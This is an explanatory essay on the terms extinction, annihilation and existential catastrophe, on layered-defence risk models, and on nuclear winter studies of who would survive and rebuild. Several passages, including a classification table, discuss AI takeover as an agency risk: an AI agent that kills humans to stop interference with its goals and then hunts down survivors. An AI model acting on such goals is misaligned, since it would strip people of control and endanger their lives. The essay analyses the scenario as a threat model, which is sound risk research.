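# Human Extinction and Human Annihilation: What the Words Mean and How They Bear on AI Risk

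## What "extinction", "annihilation" and "existential catastrophe" mean

Human extinction means that no members of the species *Homo sapiens* remain. Researchers have studied asteroid strikes, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) as possible causes, and many of them treat extinction as one of a wider group of disasters that also includes the permanent collapse of civilisation. Writers on the subject also use the word "annihilation". The literature has no agreed technical distinction between the two words, and often none is needed.

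The difference matters when people compare causes. One argument about AI is that humanity could not recover from a takeover by AI systems, because the systems would still be there afterwards, whereas a nuclear war ends. Whether that is right depends on facts about AI and nuclear war, and on whether the speaker means that nobody would survive, that some people would survive but never recover, or that something would keep looking for the survivors.

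### The two words

Merriam-Webster traces "annihilate" to the Late Latin *annihilare*, "to reduce to nothing", from *ad-* and *nihil*, "nothing". In the strict sense, annihilating humanity would leave neither people nor anything that could restore them. Extinction is a weaker condition, because a species is extinct once its last member dies, even if its frozen cells survive in a laboratory and someone might one day clone it back.

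Ordinary usage is looser. Dictionary.com's entry for *annihilate* puts "utter ruin or nonexistence" first, but a legislature can also annihilate a law by annulling it, a basketball team can annihilate its opponents, and a general can annihilate an army. The military sense has a long history and allows for degrees. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Clausewitz wrote that overcoming an enemy consists in destroying its fighting force, by death, wounds or any other means, either completely or only enough that the enemy gives up the contest. The word for "destruction" in the original German, available at German History Intersections, is *Vernichtung*, which also means annihilation. (In the Victorian translation the enemy "can" no longer continue, but in the German the enemy no longer wants to, which is a weaker condition.)

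The German historian Hans Delbrück later contrasted a strategy of annihilation, which leaves an enemy defenceless through battle, with a strategy of attrition, which aims at an acceptable negotiated peace. Marinus (2021), in *Annihilation vs. Attrition*, traces how later soldiers and scholars badly confused the two. The US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* uses "incapacitation" as a synonym for annihilation to avoid this confusion.

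Among soldiers, though, "annihilation" has meant anything from breaking an army's resistance to destroying a nation. Honig's *The Idea of Total War* traces the idea from Clausewitz, who applied it to armies, to the German general Erich Ludendorff, who argued in 1935 that total war is aimed directly at the people as well as at the armed forces. In March 1941 Hitler told his generals that the coming attack on the Soviet Union would be a "war of annihilation".

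"Extinction" means that a species no longer exists, whatever the cause. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006), about 99.9% of all species that ever lived are extinct. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, extends the term slightly to include a catastrophe that kills virtually all humans and leaves the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, so a small group could still be alive after extinction has become inevitable. A species can also go extinct without any disaster, by evolving into another one. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines humanity evolving over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species, in which case *Homo sapiens* would be extinct even though nobody need have died early.

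Authors nevertheless use the two words interchangeably. Torres's 2023 book is titled *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation*. Bostrom has used both words in his definition of existential risk. In 2002 and 2006, he wrote that such a risk would "annihilate" Earth-originating intelligent life. Bostrom (2009) changed this to "cause the extinction of", and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) refers to "premature extinction". The rest of the definition stayed nearly the same.

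Neither extinction nor annihilation implies the other. If everyone alive today decided against having children, humanity would be extinct in roughly a century, though nothing had annihilated it. Conversely, the Egyptian army in the Sinai was annihilated in Clausewitz's sense in June 1967, though most of its soldiers survived. It had about 90,000 soldiers, and according to Military Strategy Magazine it ceased to function when only a fraction of them were dead, wounded or captured. The Israelis had destroyed its aircraft, tanks and artillery, and more of its soldiers died of thirst on the retreat than from Israeli action.

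### Existential catastrophe

Much of the research on these disasters uses a third, wider term, "existential catastrophe", which means an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, by extinction or otherwise. In 2013, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to do "permanent and drastic" damage to its chances of developing in a desirable way. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Both use "humanity" to mean more than the biological species, so a descendant or successor of *Homo sapiens* might count.

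Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes that depend on the concept of technological maturity, which he defines as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- In permanent stagnation, it survives and never gets there. Civilisation might collapse and stay collapsed, level off, or collapse and recover over and over.
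- In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

Why not simply say "extinction"? Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tries that definition first and repairs it in steps. Humanity will go extinct eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the definition has to concern premature extinction. It also should not hang on the name of a species, since evolution into something equally intelligent and sentient need not be a loss. That leaves the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Greaves finds this version still too narrow, because it omits outcomes that seem about as bad:

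- A nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns.
- A totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people from then on live very poor lives.
- Extreme climate change permanently shrinks the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing the date of extinction any closer.

There is a further difficulty, which is that philosophers disagree about whether extinction would be so bad in the first place. Greaves assumes for simplicity that it would be, and uses it as a yardstick. An event then counts as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where "expected" means averaged over the possible futures according to how probable they are. In symbols, an event C qualifies if

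E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here V is the value of the future and p is the set of probabilities that the present evidence supports. p_C is p adjusted to suppose that C happens, and p_X is p adjusted to suppose that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The bracket on the right is therefore the whole value of humanity's continued existence. The fraction α is deliberately vague; Greaves suggests 90% but would accept 50%. The adjustment has to reflect what C would cause, not just what C would be evidence for. Otherwise, discovering that a dictatorship can never fall would count as a catastrophe, even though the discovery only reveals how bad the dictatorship already was.

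Measuring potential by expected value accounts for cases where recovery is possible but unlikely. One natural reading of "potential" is the best future that remains possible. Greaves objects that on this reading almost nothing destroys potential, since hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. In her example, a global dictatorship takes over, with about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best possible future is still available, yet most people would want to call the takeover an existential catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity's future is worth 100 units in expectation now, 5 if the dictatorship lasts and 0 if everyone vanishes. After the takeover, the expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or just under 6. That is a loss of about 94%, which is large enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

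An AI takeover could therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if survivors might conceivably regain control, so calling it one does not establish that recovery is impossible. Torres worries that the word "permanent", read literally, excludes a civilisation that lies in ruins for a billion years and then recovers. A definition based on expected loss avoids this problem unless it also requires permanence, an option Greaves discusses.

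"Global catastrophe" is an even looser term, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that it has no single precise definition. One proposed threshold is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another is the death of 10% of the world's population. A catastrophe at either threshold would leave billions of people alive.

### Survival, recovery and agency

Most discussions of humanity's end don't separate the questions of whether anyone survives, whether the survivors can recover, and whether an agent caused the disaster. An agent here is anything that acts towards goals, whether a person, a state or possibly an AI system.

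| Term | Does anyone survive? | Can survivors recover? | Did an agent do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | There are none | Not specified |
| Annihilation (strict sense) | No | There are none, and nothing could restore them | Not specified |
| Annihilation (military sense) | Often, in large numbers | Often | Yes |
| Omnicide | No | There are none | Yes |
| Existential catastrophe | Possibly | No, or very probably not | Not specified |

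Omnicide is the killing of every human being by an agent. It is to humanity roughly what homicide is to one person. Extinction caused by an asteroid would not be omnicide, because an asteroid is not an agent.

Recovery means that survivors persist, grow in number and regain control of their future. Survivors can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A few thousand people might last for centuries without multiplying, or a large and growing population might live permanently under the control of something else, which is disempowerment. A head count ten years after the catastrophe would not distinguish either case from recovery.

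Bostrom writes that one might expect people to rebuild civilisation eventually, even after a complete collapse following a global thermonuclear war. He therefore asks anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent to explain why people would not recover. The claim that an AI system would "still be there" is an attempt to do so. The system could continue to act against survivors, whereas the cause of a one-time catastrophe stops or fades. This explains a permanent collapse only if the system is both able and disposed to prevent recovery.

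### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) uses three layers of defence to explain why so few harmful events threaten human extinction.

To cause extinction, a hazard has to get through three layers of defense: prevention, response and resilience. Prevention stops catastrophes from starting. People tend to avoid and discourage what harms them. Response stops a catastrophe that has started from becoming global. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. People live scattered across the planet, some go for months without outside contact, some have several years' worth of stored food, and a few survivors might rebuild.

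The probability that it does so is a product:

p = c × g × e

The first factor, c, is the probability that prevention fails and the hazard causes a catastrophe. The second, g, is the probability that the catastrophe, once started, becomes global. The third, e, is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to human extinction. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, then p = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

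Halving any one factor halves p, to one in two thousand, but the effect of a cut of five percentage points depends on the factor. It halves the risk if it comes off c, lowers it by a quarter if it comes off g, and eliminates it if it comes off e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should ask which factor they can halve the most times, and that with a large enough budget it is usually best to strengthen all three layers.

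The factor e matters most when comparing AI with other dangers. If a second hazard had the same c and g but sought out survivors, so that e was 90%, the risk of extinction would be 1.8%. That is eighteen times as high as for the first hazard, although the second is no more likely to start or to become global. These numbers are made up. The claim about AI takeover is in effect a claim that e is high for AI and low for nuclear war, and it could be true even if nuclear war were the more likely catastrophe.

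The formula is sound as arithmetic because each factor is conditional on the one before, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not model how the layers affect one another. For instance, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. The formula also covers only extinction, so an AI takeover that left everyone alive but permanently powerless would not add to p, however bad it was.

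### How a catastrophe reaches the last people

Whether e is high or low depends on how a global catastrophe overcomes resilience, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the endgame. They use it to sort extinction risks into five classes. The catastrophe kills everyone in the three direct classes, while in the two indirect ones people survive it but the species loses its ability to last.

A ubiquity risk is present everywhere that people are or could plausibly be. Examples are a gamma-ray burst that strikes the whole planet and a deadly toxin spread through the atmosphere. Shelter on Earth may be useless against such a risk, and the paper's proposed remedy is to settle other planets.

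A vector risk travels with people. The obvious example is a deadly disease whose symptoms appear so late that carriers spread it everywhere before anyone notices. To kill everyone, it would still have to reach disaster shelters, submarines and isolated communities, where resilience against it is strongest.

An agency risk involves deliberate actors who try to reach everybody. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues identify this category by elimination. A cause that is neither everywhere nor carried by its victims is extremely unlikely to reach every person by chance, so something must be aiming at them. The actors could be humans, machines or aliens. Unlike a virus or a dust cloud, they can anticipate plans for survival and respond to them. A remote island protects people from a pathogen that nobody carries there, but an agent could find the island and target the people on it.

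A habitat risk damages the environment until it can no longer easily support human life. For example, an asteroid might throw up enough dust to stop people from growing food for many years. An environmental change that pushed the number of viable offspring below replacement would also be a habitat risk, and the species would then dwindle without any mass killing.

A capability risk removes something that society needs in order to last. For example, civilisation might collapse and never recover, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided would then wipe out humanity. This may take hundreds or thousands of years, so estimating p for a period such as the years to 2100, as the paper suggests, would miss most of the capability risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between habitat and capability risks isn't sharp. Roughly, habitat risks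 work through the external environment, while capability risks work through society, or even through human biology and psychology.

The endgame is only one of three labels that each hazard receives. Another describes its origin, and the third describes how it grows: all at once ("large"), in a few big steps ("leverage") or in many moderate ones ("cascading"). Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify five examples:

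| Example | Origin | Growth | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid strike causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, and a nuclear winter follows | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional war escalates to nuclear war, and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
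| An AI agent, after unforeseen rapid learning, kills humans to stop them interfering with its goals | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The first and last rows show why we need to ask both whether an agent started the catastrophe and whether an agent is still acting at the end. Terrorists whose virus killed everyone would have committed omnicide. But the endgame is a vector risk, because the virus reaches the last survivors, not the terrorists, and a virus cannot plan a way past a barrier. In the AI example, the agent is still acting at the end. In both nuclear rows, human agents act only near the start.

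Agency risk and omnicide therefore overlap without being the same. Agency risk also includes, in principle, an actor who tries to reach everyone for some other purpose and kills them by accident, which would not be omnicide. The survivors' prospects depend on whether the agent is still active and can find them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges might improve the odds of surviving both vector and agency risks. Such a refuge only has to stay sealed to keep out a pathogen, but it may also have to stay hidden from an agent.

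## Nuclear war: called annihilation, but likely to leave survivors

Nuclear war looks unlikely to cause human extinction, though writers since 1945 have described it as the annihilation of humanity. Climate models suggest that in the worst war researchers have modelled in detail, more than five billion people would starve within two years and roughly a billion would still be alive. No one can say how many of them would survive the further years of cold and hunger, but those who did would have a reasonable chance of rebuilding.

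### How "annihilation" came to mean everyone

Before Hiroshima, "annihilation" in war usually meant the destruction of an army or a people. Philosophers extended it to the species almost at once. Two days after the bombing, the French writer Albert Camus published an unsigned editorial that described a choice between "collective suicide" and the intelligent use of science. That October, Jean-Paul Sartre wrote that humanity would now have to consent, every day and every minute, to living. Bousquet (2024), in *Nuclear existentialism*, observes that both men were writing before nuclear weapons could have exterminated humanity. That became conceivable only with the hydrogen bomb, which was about a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945, and with the large Soviet and American arsenals of the mid-1960s.

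Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German-Jewish philosopher who had fled the Nazis, took the idea furthest. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) reviews the first English translation of his main work, which appeared in 2025, almost seventy years after the original. Part of its argument had reached Americans in 1956, when the magazine *Dissent* printed his essay *Reflections on the H Bomb*. Anders wrote there that creation out of nothing was once the mark of God's omnipotence, and that human beings now held the opposite power, to reduce things to nothing, which is the strict, Latin sense of "annihilation".

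Anders divided history into three chapters. In the first, all men are mortal. The Nazi extermination camps opened the second, in which all men are exterminable. The bomb opened the third, in which "mankind as a whole" is exterminable. The last step matters because people had always died within something larger that outlived them. Anders compared the famous to passengers with a great reputation aboard a ship that nobody on land has heard of, a reputation that is lost if the ship sinks.

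This is the idea behind his "second death". The dead are already gone, but others remember them, or at least live in a world they helped make. If humanity ended, Anders argued, the past would die again, because nothing would distinguish what had been from what had never been. In a 1957 passage that opens The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024), he wrote that life now lies between two kinds of nothingness, a forgotten past and a future that will never come. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau argued similarly in 1961 that people console themselves for dying with the thought of a cause or of being remembered, and that a nuclear war could destroy both.

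One can doubt the metaphysics, since Rome would still have existed even if nobody was left to know it. But extinction would end memory and defeat the purpose of whatever people had done for later generations. The second death also requires complete extinction. One surviving village with a shelf of books would prevent it, so Anders's argument depends heavily on whether a nuclear war would leave survivors.

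Anders called the attitude that tolerated such a risk "annihilism". *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?* (Grelz, 2025) explains the term as a combination of nihilism and annihilation (in German *Vernichtung*, the word Clausewitz used). Anders thought the leaders who own the bomb were nihilists in action, whatever they believed, because of what their weapons would do. He also thought that this kind of killing did not require hatred. Pollmann's *The Second Death* recounts that Anders noticed survivors in Hiroshima hardly mentioned the people who had bombed them, which he explained by the distance between the act and the suffering. He compared the bombing to spraying flies with insecticide, which nobody would call a war. Anders's annihilation therefore lacks the contest between two sides that annihilation decides in Clausewitz's sense.

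Traverso, in *Auschwitz and Hiroshima*, considers this one-sided as history, because hatred of Jews was essential to the Holocaust, while the United States bombed Japan for political ends and did not mean to exterminate the Japanese. Anders is more persuasive on who would be responsible. He argued that a nuclear war would involve so many people, machines and partial steps that no one could count as its agent. If he is right, extinction through nuclear war would not clearly be omnicide. It would also not be an agency risk, since nobody involved would be trying to kill every survivor.

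Some of these writers worried as much about a fate that leaves people alive. Grelz writes that Anders and the philosophers Karl Jaspers and Hans Jonas all thought humanity could perish either physically or "ontologically", by losing what made it human. In 1958, Jaspers compared what would now be called disempowerment and extinction. He considered totalitarian rule and nuclear war equal dangers, and refused to accept totalitarian rule to avoid nuclear war.

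### Jonathan Schell's case for extinction

Anders wrote little about how a nuclear war would kill everyone. The American journalist Jonathan Schell came to see extinction as a defining feature of the nuclear age, according to van Munster and Sylvest. For *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), he tried to find out how a nuclear war would cause it, interviewing scientists and working through official reports. His main source was a 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on a war of 10,000 megatons.

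Fallout far from the targets was a relatively small part of the danger. The Academy estimated an average dose of four rems per person in the Northern Hemisphere over twenty to thirty years, and a 2% rise in deaths from cancer. Schell expected only about two degrees Fahrenheit of cooling and worried more about ozone. Nuclear explosions produce nitric oxide, which destroys the ozone that shields the surface from ultraviolet light. If the Northern Hemisphere lost 70% of its ozone, the upper end of the Academy's range, ten minutes outdoors could cause incapacitating sunburn. People leaving fallout shelters would have to go straight back in, could not farm, and would starve. The ultraviolet light might also blind animals and insects and kill crops and the plankton at the base of the marine food chain.

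Schell did not claim that all this would happen. He acknowledged reasons to think extinction unlikely: the two sides might not fire all their weapons, the ozone loss might be moderate, and the living world might withstand even severe damage. But he argued that nobody could rule extinction out, because the effects would interact in ways that nobody could calculate.

He then argued that people have an ethical duty to treat the possibility of extinction as though it were a certainty, since the stake is infinite and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". But if any chance of extinction is infinitely bad, a one-in-a-billion chance is as bad as a one-in-two chance, and there is no reason to prefer a policy that reduces the second to the first. Almost any policy carries some tiny chance of contributing to extinction, so the rule cannot guide a choice between policies. Schell's factual claim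 does not depend on this argument, and a small probability of losing the whole future can still deserve great weight.

Schell also wrote of a "second death" in *The Fate of the Earth*, but he meant it about the future, whereas Anders meant it about the past. Schell imagines two disasters. In one, a nuclear war kills billions, but a few million people survive on a habitable planet and may one day repopulate it. In the other, a chemical sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so the species ends without anyone dying early. Schell's second death is the loss of all the generations who would have lived, which only the sterilisation causes.

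### From burning cities to famine

Scientists soon came to expect far more cooling than Schell had. In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues published the study that gave "nuclear winter" its name.

Nuclear explosions set cities alight, and burning wood, plastic, asphalt and fuel give off black soot. The heat of the fires carries some of it upwards. Sunlight then warms the soot and the air around it, which makes the smoke rise further. Satellites tracked this further rise after forest fires in British Columbia in 2017, when smoke climbed from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. At such heights, in the stratosphere, no rain washes the soot out, so it can spread around the world and stay for years.

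The soot absorbs sunlight that would otherwise reach the ground, and the surface becomes darker, colder and drier. Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov (2007), in *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, simulated the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot, roughly what a full-scale war between the United States and Russia might produce. In the simulation, the average global surface temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C for several years and was still 4 °C below normal after a decade. For comparison, the world was about 5 °C colder than today at the depth of the last ice age. Cooling on this scale kills crops with frost during the growing season or makes the season too short for them to ripen.

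Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, followed the chain to its end. They took six amounts of soot, five for wars between India and Pakistan and one for a war between the United States and Russia, and ran each through a climate model. The resulting weather went into models of maize, rice, soybeans, spring wheat, pasture and marine fisheries. They then added up the calories available in each country once its stored food had run out, assumed that international trade had stopped, and asked how many people the food could keep alive at 1,911 kilocalories a day. Four of the six scenarios show the range:

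| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The study used data for 2010 and a world population of 6.7 billion, so the largest war leaves about a billion people alive. In every scenario, hunger kills several times as many people as the explosions, and most of the hungry live in countries that nobody attacked. Fish and livestock do not make up for the lost crops.

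These figures could be too high or too low. Xia and colleagues left out most of what people would do to save themselves, such as planting hardier crops, building greenhouses or growing food that needs no sunlight. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, in their 2014 book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, argue that mushrooms grown on dead trees and bacteria fed on natural gas could in principle replace much of the harvest. But the model also assumes that each survivor gets exactly enough food and that none goes to people who will die anyway, which would not happen in a real famine. It assumes that farmers still have fuel and fertiliser, and it covers only the first two years, although the cold from the largest war would last years longer.

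Failures in other systems could add to the toll. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative white paper, warns that even a limited exchange could cut off water and power and sharply raise food prices far from any explosion, when governments were least able to cope.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

The weakest step in the argument is an early one, the estimate of how high the soot would rise. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the teams who model these wars disagree mainly about this.

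Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018), in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, modelled the smallest war in the table, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. When they put 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the upper atmosphere of their climate model, they found much the same cooling as earlier studies. They then simulated the fires as well, and none of these runs produced a nuclear winter. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far short of the usual figure, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon removed it.

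Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a fire in a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a dense South Asian city. Simulations by Benjamin Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, suggest that this difference in fuel explains much of the disagreement. When one gram of fuel burned per square centimetre of ground, the soot washed out quickly and had no effect on the global climate. With sixteen grams, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in earlier simulations.

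Researchers still have not settled the matter. A 2025 report by the US National Academies, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, found important gaps in knowledge at every step of the causal chain. Toon himself acknowledges the uncertainty. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announced a lecture he gave at Stanford that October, gives estimates of deaths ranging from none to the entire population of the Earth. By his account, explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental damage and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions, which would be close to everyone alive.

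Other recent studies mostly assume an amount of soot and refine the estimates of its consequences. Yuning Shi and colleagues at Penn State (2025) modelled maize at more than 38,000 locations. Annual production fell by 7% after a regional war and by 80% after a global one, and took between seven and twelve years to recover. Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues (2026) simulated the 100-weapon war on the border between Russia and Ukraine instead of in South Asia. The Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C in the first year, but parts of Russia cooled by 5 °C and parts of the United States by 4 °C (Piacente 2026, *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*).

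That last study, for example, used the 5 million tonnes of soot from the scenario for India and Pakistan and did not estimate how much there is to burn in Eastern Europe, according to the Russian news portal Rambler's *Ученые оценили климатические последствия ядерной войны на границе РФ и Украины*. Critics also say that such models often don't account for how soot particles tend to clump together and fall out sooner.

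The dispute matters less to the question of extinction than it first appears to. If the sceptics are right, there would be less famine, and many more people would survive. The figure of five billion deaths comes from the side that expects the most soot, and even in that side's model, about a billion people are still alive after two years.

### Who would survive

The survivors would mostly be in the Southern Hemisphere. Nearly all the likely targets are in the north, and most of the soot would start there too. The southern continents are also surrounded by more ocean, which loses heat slowly and keeps the land milder. In the largest war modelled by Xia and colleagues, most countries could not supply even the calories a body uses at rest. Australia was the main exception, because its spring wheat grew about as well as before, or better, in the cooler weather. New Zealand also suffered less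 than most countries. Xia and colleagues add that both would probably receive many refugees from hungrier places, whom they did not include in the calculation.

Fallout would not change this conclusion much. In the simulation by Ranjithkumar and colleagues, 40% of the long-lived radioactive material fell in the Southern Hemisphere within ten years. But Rambler reports that the highest total dose in distant countries was 0.9 millisieverts, well below the natural background. Radiation reached dangerous levels only in the war zone, during the first 48 hours. A larger war would spread more fallout, but the pattern agrees with the Academy's 1975 figures, which show that fallout can be deadly near the explosions and adds a modest risk of cancer elsewhere.

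In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes*, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2023) asked which island nations could both feed themselves and keep a society going. They selected islands that could grow enough food in a severe nuclear winter, then compared them on measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu came out best.

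In New Zealand, Boyd and Wilson's case study, farms produce far more food than the population eats, but they depend on imported fuel and on machinery whose parts the country cannot make. Boyd and Wilson thought that without preparation the society could break down quickly, even with plenty of food. That would be a disaster for New Zealanders and would reduce the chance of a quick recovery elsewhere, but it would still leave people who could farm by hand.

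### How few people could persist

Suppose that the models are far too optimistic and only a few thousand people survive. Could the species last?

Bad luck, such as a storm, an epidemic or a run of births with no girls, can wipe out a group of fifty. Small populations also lose genetic variation faster. Each generation loses a fraction 1/(2N) of it, where N is the effective population size, roughly the number of people who contribute children equally. The loss is 1% per generation when N = 50, or about 10% over 250 years, and 0.1% per generation when N = 500. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed, as rules of thumb, an effective size of 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep the ability to adapt in the long term. The actual population has to be several times larger, because some people are too old or too young to have children and families differ in size.

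Estimates for the smallest viable population vary widely because researchers have asked different questions. Lochran Traill, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook (2007) collected published figures for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200 individuals. The anthropologist Cameron Smith (2014) recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people for a starship on a voyage of several generations, but he wanted them to arrive in good health, with a margin for accidents. People have managed with fewer. Jody Hey (2005) inferred from genetic data that the founding population of the Americas' first peoples had an effective size of under 80. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the mainland some 10,000 years ago, and a population of probably a few thousand lived there until Europeans arrived.

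A billion survivors is hundreds of thousands of times the median figure for animals. Even a war that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000. Luisa Rodriguez (2020) worked through such a case for the Effective Altruism Forum and judged it unlikely that the survivors would die out within a generation. Their long-term survival would depend heavily on how they were spread out. Ten thousand people in one valley could probably persist, but if they were split into two hundred bands that never met, the bands might die out one after another. Scattering would also have an advantage, because no local disaster could kill everyone.

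### Whether survivors could rebuild

To recover, the survivors would have to multiply as well as persist, which could take centuries or millennia. A million people whose numbers grew by 1% a year would need about 900 years to reach eight billion. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to the rate before industrialization, they would need about 9,000 years. A billion survivors could reach eight billion in about two centuries at the faster rate.

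The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), is fairly confident that civilisation would recover. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, which suggests that its invention was not just luck. Survivors would also have domesticated crops and animals, libraries, and ruins full of refined metal, which the first farmers lacked. MacAskill also points to Hiroshima, whose population returned to its previous level within about a decade. This is weaker evidence for recovery from a global collapse, because Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan and the whole world would have no outside help.

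Industry would be harder to rebuild. It has arisen from scratch only once, in Britain, where coal lay close to the surface. People have since dug up most of the coal and oil that is easy to reach, and extracting the rest often requires machines that run on fossil fuel. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to restarting civilisation, thinks that a second industrial revolution without fossil fuels would be slower and more difficult, though not necessarily impossible. Charcoal can smelt iron, as it still does in Brazil, and rivers and wind can drive machinery, but charcoal needs large forests, which compete with food crops for land.

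None of this proves that civilisation would recover, since there has never been a global collapse and the past societies that collapsed had neighbours. But Bostrom asks for an explanation of why a collapse would be permanent, and that explanation would have to cover every group on every continent for thousands of years. Scarce coal is a reason to expect a slower recovery, but it is a much less convincing reason to expect none at all, particularly if a country such as Australia kept some of its industry throughout.

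### How extinction could still follow

The best case for extinction combines damage to the habitat with a later disaster.

Recent research has revived Schell's concern about ozone. Modern warheads are smaller than those of the 1970s and would put less nitric oxide into the stratosphere, but soot also destroys ozone by heating the stratosphere. Charles Bardeen and colleagues (2021) found that 150 million tonnes of soot would cut the world's ozone by up to 75%, with losses lasting fifteen years. The soot would block ultraviolet light at first, but it would thin out before the ozone recovered. People in the tropics who had survived the cold would then face extreme ultraviolet light for about four years. Shi and colleagues estimated that ultraviolet damage could reduce the maize harvest by a further 7%, several years after the war.

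Cold, famine, ultraviolet light, disease and fighting over food might together kill everyone, though none of them could alone. Toon's lecture announcement says nuclear winter would physically resemble the aftermath of the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago and wiped out about 75% of known species. But it also describes the asteroid's effects as more extreme, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that some scholars expect groups of people to survive even an impact of that size. Humans also survived the volcanic winter that followed the eruption of Toba 74,000 years ago, without stored grain or knowledge of what was happening. The severity of that winter is uncertain. Researchers once believed that the eruption had nearly wiped humans out, but more recent evidence suggests that it did not.

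The more serious possibility is that a later disaster kills the survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. Using the survival record of the genus *Homo*, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) put the risk of extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 per year. If the survivors lived in scattered farming communities and took 10,000 years to recover, their total risk at that rate would be at most a little over 1%. The record comes from people who were few and had only simple tools, so it may be a fair guide to such a world.

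The estimate does not cover man-made dangers, however. An engineered virus might escape from an abandoned laboratory, or a recovering society might build nuclear weapons again before it had rebuilt any means of surviving their use. Seth Baum has also cautioned that the estimate overlooks how natural hazards interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation, which would matter most in the early years, while survivors still relied on what was left of those systems. Extinction by this route seems possible, but it would require a second disaster that reached every survivor. Forecasters consider extinction through nuclear war far less likely than a nuclear catastrophe, and a RAND study of AI and extinction found that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough even for an AI that set out to kill everyone.

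A nuclear war could therefore annihilate, in the military sense, the countries that fought it. The evidence does not support saying that it would annihilate humanity as a whole in the strict sense.

### Why the danger fades

A warhead explodes once, and the damage it does afterwards weakens with time. In the study by Ranjithkumar and colleagues, the soot clears in about four years and the climate returns to normal in about six. After a full-scale war, the cold would last more than a decade. Deaths from skin cancer would continue for much longer, though they would not threaten the species. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates these deaths in the United States, China and Russia, and finds that they would continue for a century, long after ultraviolet levels had returned to normal, because early exposure raises a person's risk for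 life.

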